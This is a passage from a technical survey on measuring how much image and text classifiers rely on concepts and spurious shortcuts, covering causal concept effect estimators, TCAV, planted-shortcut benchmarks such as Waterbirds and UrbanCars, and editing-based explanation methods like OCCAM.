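No program can redraw an ordinary photograph with one concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues train a network called a conditional variational autoencoder to approximate g. An encoder compresses an image into a short code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training also shapes the codes so that a randomly drawn one decodes into a plausible new image. The model is "conditional" because both parts also receive the concept and the class label, which ideally leaves the code to describe everything else.

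The sampling estimator, Dec-CaCE, uses only the decoder. It draws a random code and decodes it twice with the same label, once with the concept on and once with it off. The estimate is the average difference between the classifier's scores for the two generated images.

The editing estimator, EncDec-CaCE, encodes a real image, decodes the code with the concept flipped, and compares the classifier's scores for the original and generated images. This gives an effect for each image, so an analyst can average over any group, such as the images the classifier gets wrong.

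Besides the bars, Goyal and colleagues tested both estimators on COCO-Miniplaces, a set of composite photographs. The idea comes from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), in which Yang and Kim cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them into scenes from another collection, MiniPlaces. Goyal and colleagues pasted a single object, always at the same size and position, into pictures of bathrooms and showers, and a ResNet-50 had to tell the two kinds of room apart. The true effect is again easy to compute, because the experimenter can paste the object in or leave it out.

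The experiment used bathrooms and showers because they were the two hardest scenes to tell apart. With easier pairs, the classifier learned to ignore the object, so the object's true effect was 0. Whether a classifier comes to rely on a correlation thus depends partly on how hard the intended task is.

| Pictures and split | True effect | Sampling estimator | Editing estimator | Conditional difference |
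|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Bars, 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 60/40 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| Rooms, 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |
| Rooms, 95/5 | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| Rooms, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |

The sampling estimator is never off by more than about 0.06. The editing estimator recovers roughly half of the true effect in most of the strongly correlated cases, and almost none of it for the bars with the 99/50 split. In three of the eight rows, it is further from the truth than the conditional difference, which it was meant to improve on.

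For the rooms, the true effect is the effect of pasting in an object, which also hides part of the scene. Yang and Kim's scene classifier correctly classified 94.0% of pictures with a pasted object and 95.5% of the same scenes without one, even though the objects in their collection carried no information about the scene. The true effect therefore includes any effect of hiding part of the scene, though this is probably small here.

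Both estimators came close to the true effect on Colored-MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which each digit has its own typical colour and σ sets how far individual colours vary from it. Goyal and colleagues grouped the colours into 13 values. As σ rose from 0.02 to 0.05 and colour became less informative, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058. The sampling estimate fell from 0.097 to 0.061 and the editing estimate from 0.099 to 0.062. The conditional difference fell from 0.154 to 0.118 and was too high throughout.

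Colour affected a very deep classifier more than a shallow one trained on the same digits. In tests on these digits, an autoencoder with convolutional layers also gave estimates 8 to 49% closer to the truth than one with only fully connected layers.

### Why editing a real image can go wrong

Goyal and colleagues do not explain why the editing estimator is so often low. One likely source of error is that it compares a real image with a generated one, so any difference between real and generated images, such as blur, counts as an effect of the concept. The sampling estimator compares two generated images, which are presumably about equally blurred.

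Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe the same problem with text. They study reward models, which score the responses of language models, and measure how much the reward depends on an attribute such as positive tone. A language model asked to rewrite a response in a negative tone also tends to correct its typos, so comparing the rewrite with the original mixes the effects of the two changes. They therefore have the rewrite itself rewritten in a positive tone and compare the two rewrites, both of which have correct spelling. They prove that this gives the correct average effect if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and contribute additively to the reward.

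The equivalent for images would be to decode a real image's code twice, once with its own concept value and once with the other. Goyal and colleagues do not report trying this, and it might not be enough. If generating an image only shifted every score by the same amount, the error would cancel whenever half of the images had the concept, because the shift would be added for one half and subtracted for the other. But half of the bars are red with the 99/1 split, and the estimate is still 0.30 instead of 0.58. Perhaps the code keeps some information about the original colour, so flipping the concept only partly changes the bar. Looking at the generated bars could settle this.

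### Blond hair in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs labelled with attributes such as glasses, smiling and hair colour. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to classify the faces as male or female, using photographs chosen so that blond hair was more common among the women. Nobody can photograph the same person again with only the hair colour changed, so the true effect of hair colour on the networks' output is unknown. They instead changed the hair colour with StarGAN, an image generator that others had shown could do this realistically.

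| Blond among women / men | StarGAN reference | Sampling estimator | Editing estimator | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 | 0.978 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.000 |

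The editing estimator is within 0.01 of the reference in every row, although it was the less reliable estimator on the bars and the rooms. The reference has the same design, comparing each real photograph with a version that StarGAN has altered. The two could therefore share an error, and the higher values from the sampling estimator may be closer to the truth. StarGAN is also a trained generator and could have learned to change other things along with the hair. The table is therefore much stronger evidence that the two generators agree than that either is right.

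One network was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one woman with glasses, its predicted probability that she was a woman fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the autoencoder removed the glasses. For a network trained with a 60/40 split, removing the glasses from another face lowered the probability from 0.94 to 0.92.

### Confounding inside the autoencoder

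The autoencoder learns from the same correlated photographs as the classifier, so it can reproduce their correlations, as learned fills for masked patches do. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it may generate cars when someone asks for bicycles. The estimate would then include the classifier's response to the cars.

Their experiments with a known answer hardly test for this. In the bar and room pictures, the experimenters linked the concept only to the class label, which the autoencoder receives as an input. Among horizontal bars the colour is random, so no confounding remains once the label is fixed. The estimator in effect compares images that share a label, as in the job-training example with motivation. On street photographs, it would need an input for every common cause of cars and bicycles. CelebA is more realistic, since blond hair may go with make-up or age even among women, but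 the true effect there is unknown.

They propose two checks for cases without a known answer. The first treats the class label as the concept, whose effect should be large. On Colored-MNIST, the average effect of the digit was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2. The second adds a meaningless mark to a random half of the images. The mark's effect should be close to 0, and they found 0.003. They think failing a check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but passing does not prove them right.

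The random mark is an especially lenient test because it is unrelated to everything else in the images. An autoencoder that always drew cars next to bicycles would pass both checks. A harder test would use a concept that is correlated with others but has no effect on the classifier, like colour in the 60/40 bars. Both estimators pass that test (0.02 and 0.00), though with the help of the label.

### TCAV on its own scale

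A TCAV score is a fraction of images, and *α-TCAV* (2026) explains that a value near 1 means a mostly positive influence, 0.5 a neutral one and 0 a mostly negative one. A score of 0.76 where the true effect is 0.00 is therefore 0.26 above neutral, not an error of 0.76. For bars with no correlation between colour and orientation, Goyal and colleagues report a TCAV score of 0 and count it as correct, although in the usual reading it would mean that the concept lowered the class score for every image.

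Because TCAV counts only signs, it would also be 1.0 if a step towards red raised the score for "horizontal" by a millionth in every picture, although the causal effect would be practically 0. The 1.0 for the 90/10 bars may therefore be calculated correctly, and Goyal and colleagues say only that the correlation "probably" fooled TCAV. Kim and colleagues mention that a different metric could take the size of the changes into account. Whether or not the usual score is calculated correctly, it is misleading for someone who wants to know how much a classifier relies on colour.

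Some of the trouble may come from how the analyst finds the concept's direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested networks that were insensitive to a concept, so the score should be 0.5. Directions from the usual linear classifier did not always give this value. Directions fitted to the activation pattern associated with the concept gave exactly 0.5 on two of the networks.

Some evidence also supports TCAV. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers on pictures with a pasted dog, which appeared in only one kind of scene for the first classifier and in all ten for the last. When they removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests, the first classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 78%, and the last one's only from 95% to 93%. Differences in TCAV between the classifiers followed these drops more closely than any saliency method did, which suggests that TCAV is at least somewhat related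 to reliance. But a dog that appears in only one kind of scene is also more strongly correlated with that scene, so a score that measures only correlation could have passed this test.

### Later uses of the measure

For photographs, later groups have replaced the autoencoder with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, or changed concepts gradually. Much other work has moved to text, where a person can change one concept by rewriting a sentence.

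Two of the measure's inventors also worked on *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to avoid generating examples. The method retrains a language model so that its internal representation of a text no longer contains the concept, then compares predictions made with and without the concept. The retraining uses extra tasks derived from a causal graph of the problem, which the analyst has to supply.

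For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what the reviews said about food, service, ambience or noise, which produced 15,089 texts in total. The difference in a model's output between two versions of a review is the individual causal concept effect, and its average over pairs estimates CaCE. People also gave each version a star rating, so the effect on the model can be compared with the effect on readers. Changing the food from bad to good raised readers' ratings by 1.84 stars and a language model's by 1.90. For service the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the model reacted to service more strongly than people did.

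Abraham and colleagues then checked how well explanation methods predicted the individual effects. Their simple baseline uses another real review with the desired properties in place of the edited one. The conditional difference, TCAV and CausaLM all failed to beat it, and only two other methods matched it on any of the three error measures. This is partly due to how the comparison is set up, because the conditional difference gives the same answer for every review and TCAV does not account for which way the concept will change.

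Human edits are only one possible g. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) specifies the whole process, using equations for the concepts and a language model to write the text. In its job applications, changing the applicant's gender can also change education and work experience before the model writes the new version. Everything else stays fixed, including the writer's persona, so the effect is known exactly for this artificial world.

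The ranking of methods changed with the process. On the restaurant reviews, asking a language model to edit the text predicted the effects better than finding a similar real text. On the new data it did worse, with an average error of 0.55 compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. Even the best method put the effects of two changes in the right order only 74% of the time. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps only if human edits are the reference. A method that does well against one g may do badly against another, and this presumably holds for photographs too.

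Other researchers apply the measure to concept bottleneck models, where intervening is easy because the concepts are numbers inside the model. *TRACE* (2026) applies it to a model that uses 18 concepts to assess how brain tumours respond to treatment. Ten concepts had an effect above 0.1, and three had an effect of exactly 0. Those three included absolute changes in tumour size, which suggests that the model uses percentage changes instead. These effects measure how the concepts influence the prediction, but not what in the scan produced the concept values.

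Setting a concept to "absent" can change a model's output even when the concept is already absent from the picture. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) examined a bottleneck model for 200 bird species that predicted 112 attributes with 97.7% accuracy. The researchers set each attribute to "absent" in turn and added up the changes in the output. Attributes that the labels already listed as absent accounted for 58.4% of the total. Setting such an attribute to absent should do nothing, so the model must have given many of them values above zero. Leakage could be the reason, since small values can carry extra information about the bird. Ordinary mistakes may also contribute. At 97.7% accuracy, the model gets two or three attributes wrong per picture, and deleting one that it wrongly predicted as present could change the output a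 lot. The paper's alternative design, which predicted the attributes with 99.6% accuracy, reduced the share to 8.7%.

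## Testing explanations on classifiers trained with a planted shortcut

Researchers can calculate the true effect of a concept when the images are computer-drawn bars. A related design uses photographs to test whether an explanation method detects a shortcut planted by the experimenter. The experimenter adds a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class at a chosen rate and trains a classifier on them. The experimenter then runs a controlled test, such as adding the cue to new images, to confirm that the classifier uses it. Finally, the experimenter applies the explanation method and checks whether it identifies the cue.

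The confirmation step matters because networks do not use every cue that predicts the label. In the coloured-bar experiment, one network ignored colour despite a 90/10 split. Networks can also prefer the less reliable of two cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label. When both colours were 90% reliable, the network favoured the larger shape. With the circle four times as large as the square, it favoured the circle even when the circle was less reliable. They use "availability" to mean how easily a network can extract a feature. Availability may help explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

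### Waterbirds, UrbanCars and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known dataset of this kind, which places photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

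Bird type and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these groups. A ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. For hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so the large gaps appeared only on the test images.

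A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on waterbirds on land, and one that guessed at random would score about 50% in every group. The network's 60.0% therefore suggests that it uses both bird and background. But this score does not isolate reliance on the background, because the birds in one group may be harder to recognise than those in another. Showing the network the same birds on both backgrounds removes this problem.

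In UrbanCars, a classifier has to separate "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks, and it can use two shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, placed each car on an urban or rural background with a second object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the supplement, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023).

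Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects performance on images like these 20 and cannot show which shortcut caused the errors. Li and colleagues therefore also report how much accuracy drops when only the background is unusual and when only the object is. They found that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

An explanation is most useful if it reveals a shortcut that nobody thought to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned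 to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the planted cue. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for each cue.

Heat maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it. On hand X-rays, the maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network uses it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it detected the tag and the stripes only if the analyst tested for them specifically. Neither kind of explanation reliably detected the blurred background, even when the analyst knew about it.

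Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
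| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unsuspected shortcuts. The medians are slightly more encouraging: people without a warning who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious classifier one point lower than the normal one. But a rating of 3 is unlikely to stop a hospital from using a classifier.

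Another of their tests was very strict because it compared the two networks' explanations only on images without the cue, where no heat map could have marked it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective, and proposed a score for comparing explanation methods of every type. However, a measurable difference between two networks' explanations is of limited use to an engineer who has only one network and does not know which kind it is.

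Newer tools mostly look for patterns across many images instead of having a person inspect one heat map at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an earlier example, SpRAy, a 2019 method that sorts heat maps into clusters, so that images on which the network uses an unusual strategy may end up together. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heat maps with maps of the objects in each image. This method detected shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of images. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare the image regions that three networks rely on: the one under test, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. The user has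 to suspect an attribute, such as sex, but need not know where in the image it shows.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that take both an image and a text, and flags predictions that depend unusually heavily on one of the two. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms. With a looser threshold, it flagged 81.0% of the text shortcuts but also 4.4% to 6.7% of the inputs without a shortcut.

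*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) can indicate that a list of concepts is incomplete. It splits the variation in a layer's activations among the listed concepts and the label, and reports how much remains unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the network uses something not on the list, or only that it encodes a listed concept in a way the linear method misses.

One test for false alarms used skin-cancer photographs with a microscope lens pasted in. It included a network that had never seen the lens in training and so could not have learned it as a shortcut. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test photographs rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that an ordinary probe assigned to the lens rose to as much as 12%, while the importance ICON assigned to it stayed below 1% in the last two layers. For networks that had learned the shortcut, the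 importance ICON assigned to the lens in the output layer rose to 43% as the planted rate increased. When concepts overlap, ICON assigns their shared variation to the strongest one. This prevents many false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut that is closely correlated with a stronger concept.

These tools need less advance knowledge than TCAV did in 2022, but most still need some, such as a suspected attribute, a list of concepts or a comparison network.

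### Hide and Seek

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, use masking to measure reliance on concepts that the user describes in words. For "smiling", the method first computes a vector with SigLIP, a network trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. It adjusts the vectors so that related concepts, such as "bald" and "male", overlap less. It then retrieves the 50 images that match the concept best and hides the best-matching patches in each, about 7% of the image. There are seven ways of filling the gap, including blur, black, noise and a change of hue. For each image, the method keeps the fill that changes the SigLIP vector most nearly in the direction of the concept. The score for one image x is

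M(x) − M(x̃),

where M is the classifier's probability for the class and x̃ is the masked image. The overall score is the average over the 50 images divided by the standard deviation.

The division is meant to penalise noisy concepts, but it makes the overall score measure the consistency of a concept's effects more than their size. If every effect were half as large, the score would stay the same. A concept that always changes the probability by about 0.01 could outrank one that changes it by 0.5 in half of the images.

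On CelebA with a ResNet-18, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with reference values, compared with 0.32 for TCAV. But the reference values also came from masking, which favours a masking method. Tokas and colleagues therefore added an experiment with a planted shortcut. They put a solid block at a fixed position in the training images, with a different colour for each class. They raised the share of images with a block from 0% to 100% in 11 steps and trained a separate classifier at each step. As a classifier relies more on the blocks, its accuracy on clean images should fall, and so should the scores of real concepts. The table shows the correlation between clean accuracy and the average absolute score of the real concepts (26 for CelebA and 103 for COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes).

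| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

PCBM, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, approximates the classifier using only named concepts and uses its weights as the scores. Two versions did fairly well on faces, but their correlations reversed on everyday scenes. TCAV's correlations were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because its score does not measure the size of effects. A caption in the paper gives the second quantity as the accuracy gap (clean accuracy minus accuracy on images with blocks) instead of clean accuracy, but both should fall as reliance on the blocks grows.

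Hide and Seek was clearly the most consistent, but the experiment did not require any method to find the block. It shows that Hide and Seek's scores for real concepts shrink when a classifier stops using them. A user with a single classifier would see low scores, but would have no version without the shortcut for comparison and no hint that coloured blocks were the reason. To find the block, the user would have to type in something like "red square". The method also cannot test concepts without a location, such as lighting, because there is nothing to mask.

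### Training a classifier to have better-looking explanations

If a heat map shows that a classifier relies on the background, one could train the classifier until the map looks right. Explanation-guided training does this by adding objectives based on regions that people have marked as relevant. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) examined whether such training changes what the classifier relies on or only the map.

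They placed clothes from Fashion-MNIST on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They compared four objectives:

- Sufficiency trains the classifier to recognise the garment on a plain background.
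- Uncertainty trains it to give all ten classes equal probability when the garment is hidden.
- Invariance penalises heat-map values outside the garment.
- Alignment rewards a heat map that matches the garment's outline.

The main test used images in which the shortcut matched the label only by chance. Sufficiency improved accuracy on these images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and Alignment improved it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the heat map that fell on the garment by up to 14 points. These accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues report each objective at the strength that worked best on those same test images. Uncertainty rarely helped, and the benefits did not reliably add up when all four objectives were combined.

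They also tested reliance more directly, with images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. Sufficiency shifted the classifier towards the garment most clearly for corner squares and for backgrounds with a strong correlation. Both shortcuts are separable, so the garment can be cut out without them, and the classifier then trains on images that keep the label but lack the shortcut. Sufficiency helped much less with a colour cast, which also covers the garment and so remains after the garment is cut out.

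Invariance and Alignment leave the training images unchanged, and the classifier can satisfy them by changing its gradients without giving up the shortcut. The new map may then look better but be less accurate than the old one that highlighted the corner square. With squares that matched the label 95% of the time, the combined objective moved both the classifier and its maps towards the garment, but the maps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the output when altered. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had moved further towards the garment than the classifier had. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that penalties meant to suppress shortcuts sometimes suppress causal features too.

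### When the object and the shortcut always occur together

Suppose that every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A rule based on birds and a rule based on backgrounds then give the same answer for every training image, so the labels don't distinguish between them, and there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Which rule the network learns depends on other factors, such as which feature is easier to extract from the image. The two rules still give different answers for a test image of a waterbird in a forest.

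Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built this version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds. The test set had 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so any difference between the two predictions for a bird was due to the background. They trained DINOv2, a vision transformer already pretrained on a large collection of images. Its worst-group accuracy was 51.6%, about what guessing would give. A classifier that used only the background would have scored 0%, so the network had apparently learned something about birds too, perhaps because of its pretraining.

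Fel and colleagues then used 128 images of 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, to find how the network's activations changed with the background. These images had no bird labels. Penalising the network for relying on that change raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. By holding the bird fixed while the background changed, the pairs provided information about which feature is the right one, which the original training set lacks.

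### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than most natural ones. A tag has sharp edges and a known position, and the experimenter knows which images contain it. Natural shortcuts may change position between images or appear in only a few, and Achara and colleagues point out that most heat-map studies assume a person can see the cue. Real photographs also tend to contain several shortcuts at once. Failing to detect a planted tag is therefore strong evidence against a method, but detecting one is much weaker evidence that the method would find a subtler shortcut, such as a slight difference between two scanners. Dembinsky and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for natural shortcuts.

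Some successes involve shortcuts that arose naturally. Rane and colleagues applied ICON to a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans, with 60% accuracy. ICON identified the person's sex as a shortcut, while a probe gave ambiguous results.

Li and colleagues found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and a ResNet-50's saliency maps highlighted it. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have one, so ordinary testing could not expose the problem. They confirmed the shortcut as they would a planted one, by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. The network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Its average probability for "carton" across all images rose from 0.07% to about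 7.6%.

A different overlay would be a useful control, since a ResNet-50 also labeled some photographs "carton" when half of their patches were blacked out. But the watermark also affected models that had never trained on ImageNet's labels. Versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions on the web, became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton photographs in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models.

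## Editing photographs to test which concepts a classifier uses

A watermark is easy to add because it lies on top of everything else in the photograph, but most concepts are harder to change. Removing a car from a street scene requires filling in the road behind it, and darkening a dog's fur requires recolouring it while preserving the light and shadow. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues had to train a small generator on each dataset to make edits like these. Researchers can now use general-purpose models trained on very large image collections. An inpainting model fills a hole with content that fits its surroundings, and an instruction-based editor changes a photograph to follow a written instruction such as "change the fur color to black".

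With these tools, anyone who can query a classifier can compare its output before and after changing a named concept in a photograph. The main objection is that the edit may change other things too.

### Removing one object at a time

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automate the test by chaining three existing models:

1. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, lists the concepts it finds in a photograph, such as "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw".
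2. SAM3, a segmentation model, outlines each concept. Concepts that it cannot outline drop out.
3. LaMa, an inpainting model, removes one outlined region at a time.
4. The classifier scores each edited photograph.

The effect of concept k is

s_k = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃_k),

where ŷ is the label the classifier gave the original photograph x, and x̃_k is the photograph without the concept. The user does not have to suspect anything in advance, because the list of concepts comes from the picture.

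Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a 2025 method that locates concepts through the classifier's internal activations. For each network, they used 15,380 photographs from Broden, a collection with detailed labels for objects, parts and materials, and removed the regions each method identified in the same way. The table gives the drop in confidence as a percentage of the original confidence, both averaged over a photograph's concepts and for the concept with the largest drop.

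| Network | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop, CE-FAM | Largest drop, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

OCCAM also produced a usable region for 99.6% of photographs, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

The comparison treats a larger drop as a sign of a better explanation, but removing more of the picture can also produce a larger drop. Russo and colleagues record how much of the image each region covers, but use this only to exclude regions covering 99% or more, so a region covering 98% would still count as a concept with a strong effect. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether OCCAM finds more important concepts or just larger ones. Matching the two methods' regions by area would help, as would removing a region of the same size and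 shape from elsewhere in the photograph.

The largest drop also tends to grow with the number of concepts a method proposes, and the comparison does not adjust for this. The metrics count a rise in confidence as zero, so even random changes would produce a positive average.

The size of the removed area probably affects the results a good deal. Russo and colleagues store the measured effects in a database, which a language model uses to write a report on each class. According to their example report, the classifier relies on "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage" and hardly on the beak or the eye. But the outlines for those five terms presumably all cover most of the bird, so removing any of them also removes the beak and the eye. Removing only the eye leaves the rest of the parrot, which may be enough for the label. One would therefore expect these results whether or not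 the classifier uses the beak. Human and AI judges gave such reports an average of 4.78 out of 5 for how well the text fitted a set of pictures, but they did not rate whether it described the classifier correctly.

In another experiment, Russo and colleagues did adjust for size. They ranked concepts for several versions of CLIP and for SigLIP, then removed the top three one by one. The best CLIP model's accuracy fell from 77% to 27%, 13% and 8%, while SigLIP's fell from 78% to 29%, 17% and 14%. They suggest that SigLIP relies on more of the picture. However, they did not remove other objects of similar size for comparison, and removing any prominent part of the scene may lower accuracy to some extent.

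One of SigLIP's top concepts for "volleyball" was "youth". A segmenter can only outline the young person, so inpainting removes the player. Testing whether SigLIP uses youth would require keeping the player and changing only their age.

### Changing a property by degrees

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, keep the object and change one of its properties gradually. Their editor is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, it predicts the noise both with the instruction c and without it, and combines the predictions as

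e(z, ∅) + s · (e(z, c) − e(z, ∅)),

where z is the unfinished picture and s is the guidance scale. A larger s gives the instruction more influence. Running the editor at a series of scales from about 1 to 15 produces a row of pictures in which, for example, a dog's fur gets steadily darker.

The classifier scores every picture in the row. The expected property gradient magnitude is the average size of the change from one picture to the next:

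E[|∇F|] = (1/N) Σ |∇F(I_x)|,

where N is the number of pictures, I_x is the picture with property value x, and F is the classifier's output. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by about one percentage point per step. With only two pictures, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs, which is close to the causal concept effect for a single image.

The intermediate pictures matter when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler imagine a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might predict "old" for grey hair but "young" again for white hair, which some young people choose. Comparing only brown with white would show no effect.

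They tested the method on cats and dogs. One network was trained on animals of all colours, a second only on dark cats and light dogs, and a third only on light cats and dark dogs. The two biased networks were over 92% accurate on new pictures with the same bias, but only 46% and 48% accurate when the colours were reversed. A network that used only fur colour would have scored close to 0% on the reversed pictures, so both had also learned something else about the animals. The table shows the results of editing one photograph of a light-furred dog.

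| Training animals | Score for fur colour | Score for background | Did darker fur flip the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

Fur colour clearly mattered more than the background, but its scores hardly distinguish the biased networks from the unbiased one. The settings in Penzel and Denzler's supplement imply a row of 92 pictures, so the unbiased network's score of 0.0099 corresponds to a total change in output of about 0.9. That network always predicted "dog", so its output for "cat" stayed below 0.5 and could not have risen steadily by 0.9. The output apparently went up and down, and the score adds up the changes in both directions. The difference between the networks was clearer when Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test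 set. The unbiased network then scored 0.0015 on average, and the biased ones 0.0047 and 0.0031.

A permutation test checks whether a score is noise by shuffling the outputs into 10,000 random orders and recomputing the score for each. Suppose the outputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Neighbouring values differ by 0.1, and nearly every other order gives larger differences, so the original order stands out. The test therefore detects an orderly response of any size. For one network, changing the background behind ten cats gave a score of only 0.00004, which was still significant. A side effect that grows with the guidance scale would also be significant, so significance does not show that the named property caused the change.

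Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would flip the label. For the biased networks, it was right 84% and 82% of the time, while the best saliency methods reached about 68% and 67%. This comparison is rather one-sided, because the score comes from the classifier's outputs along the row, and the first and last outputs already show whether the label flipped. The saliency methods used only the change in their heat maps.

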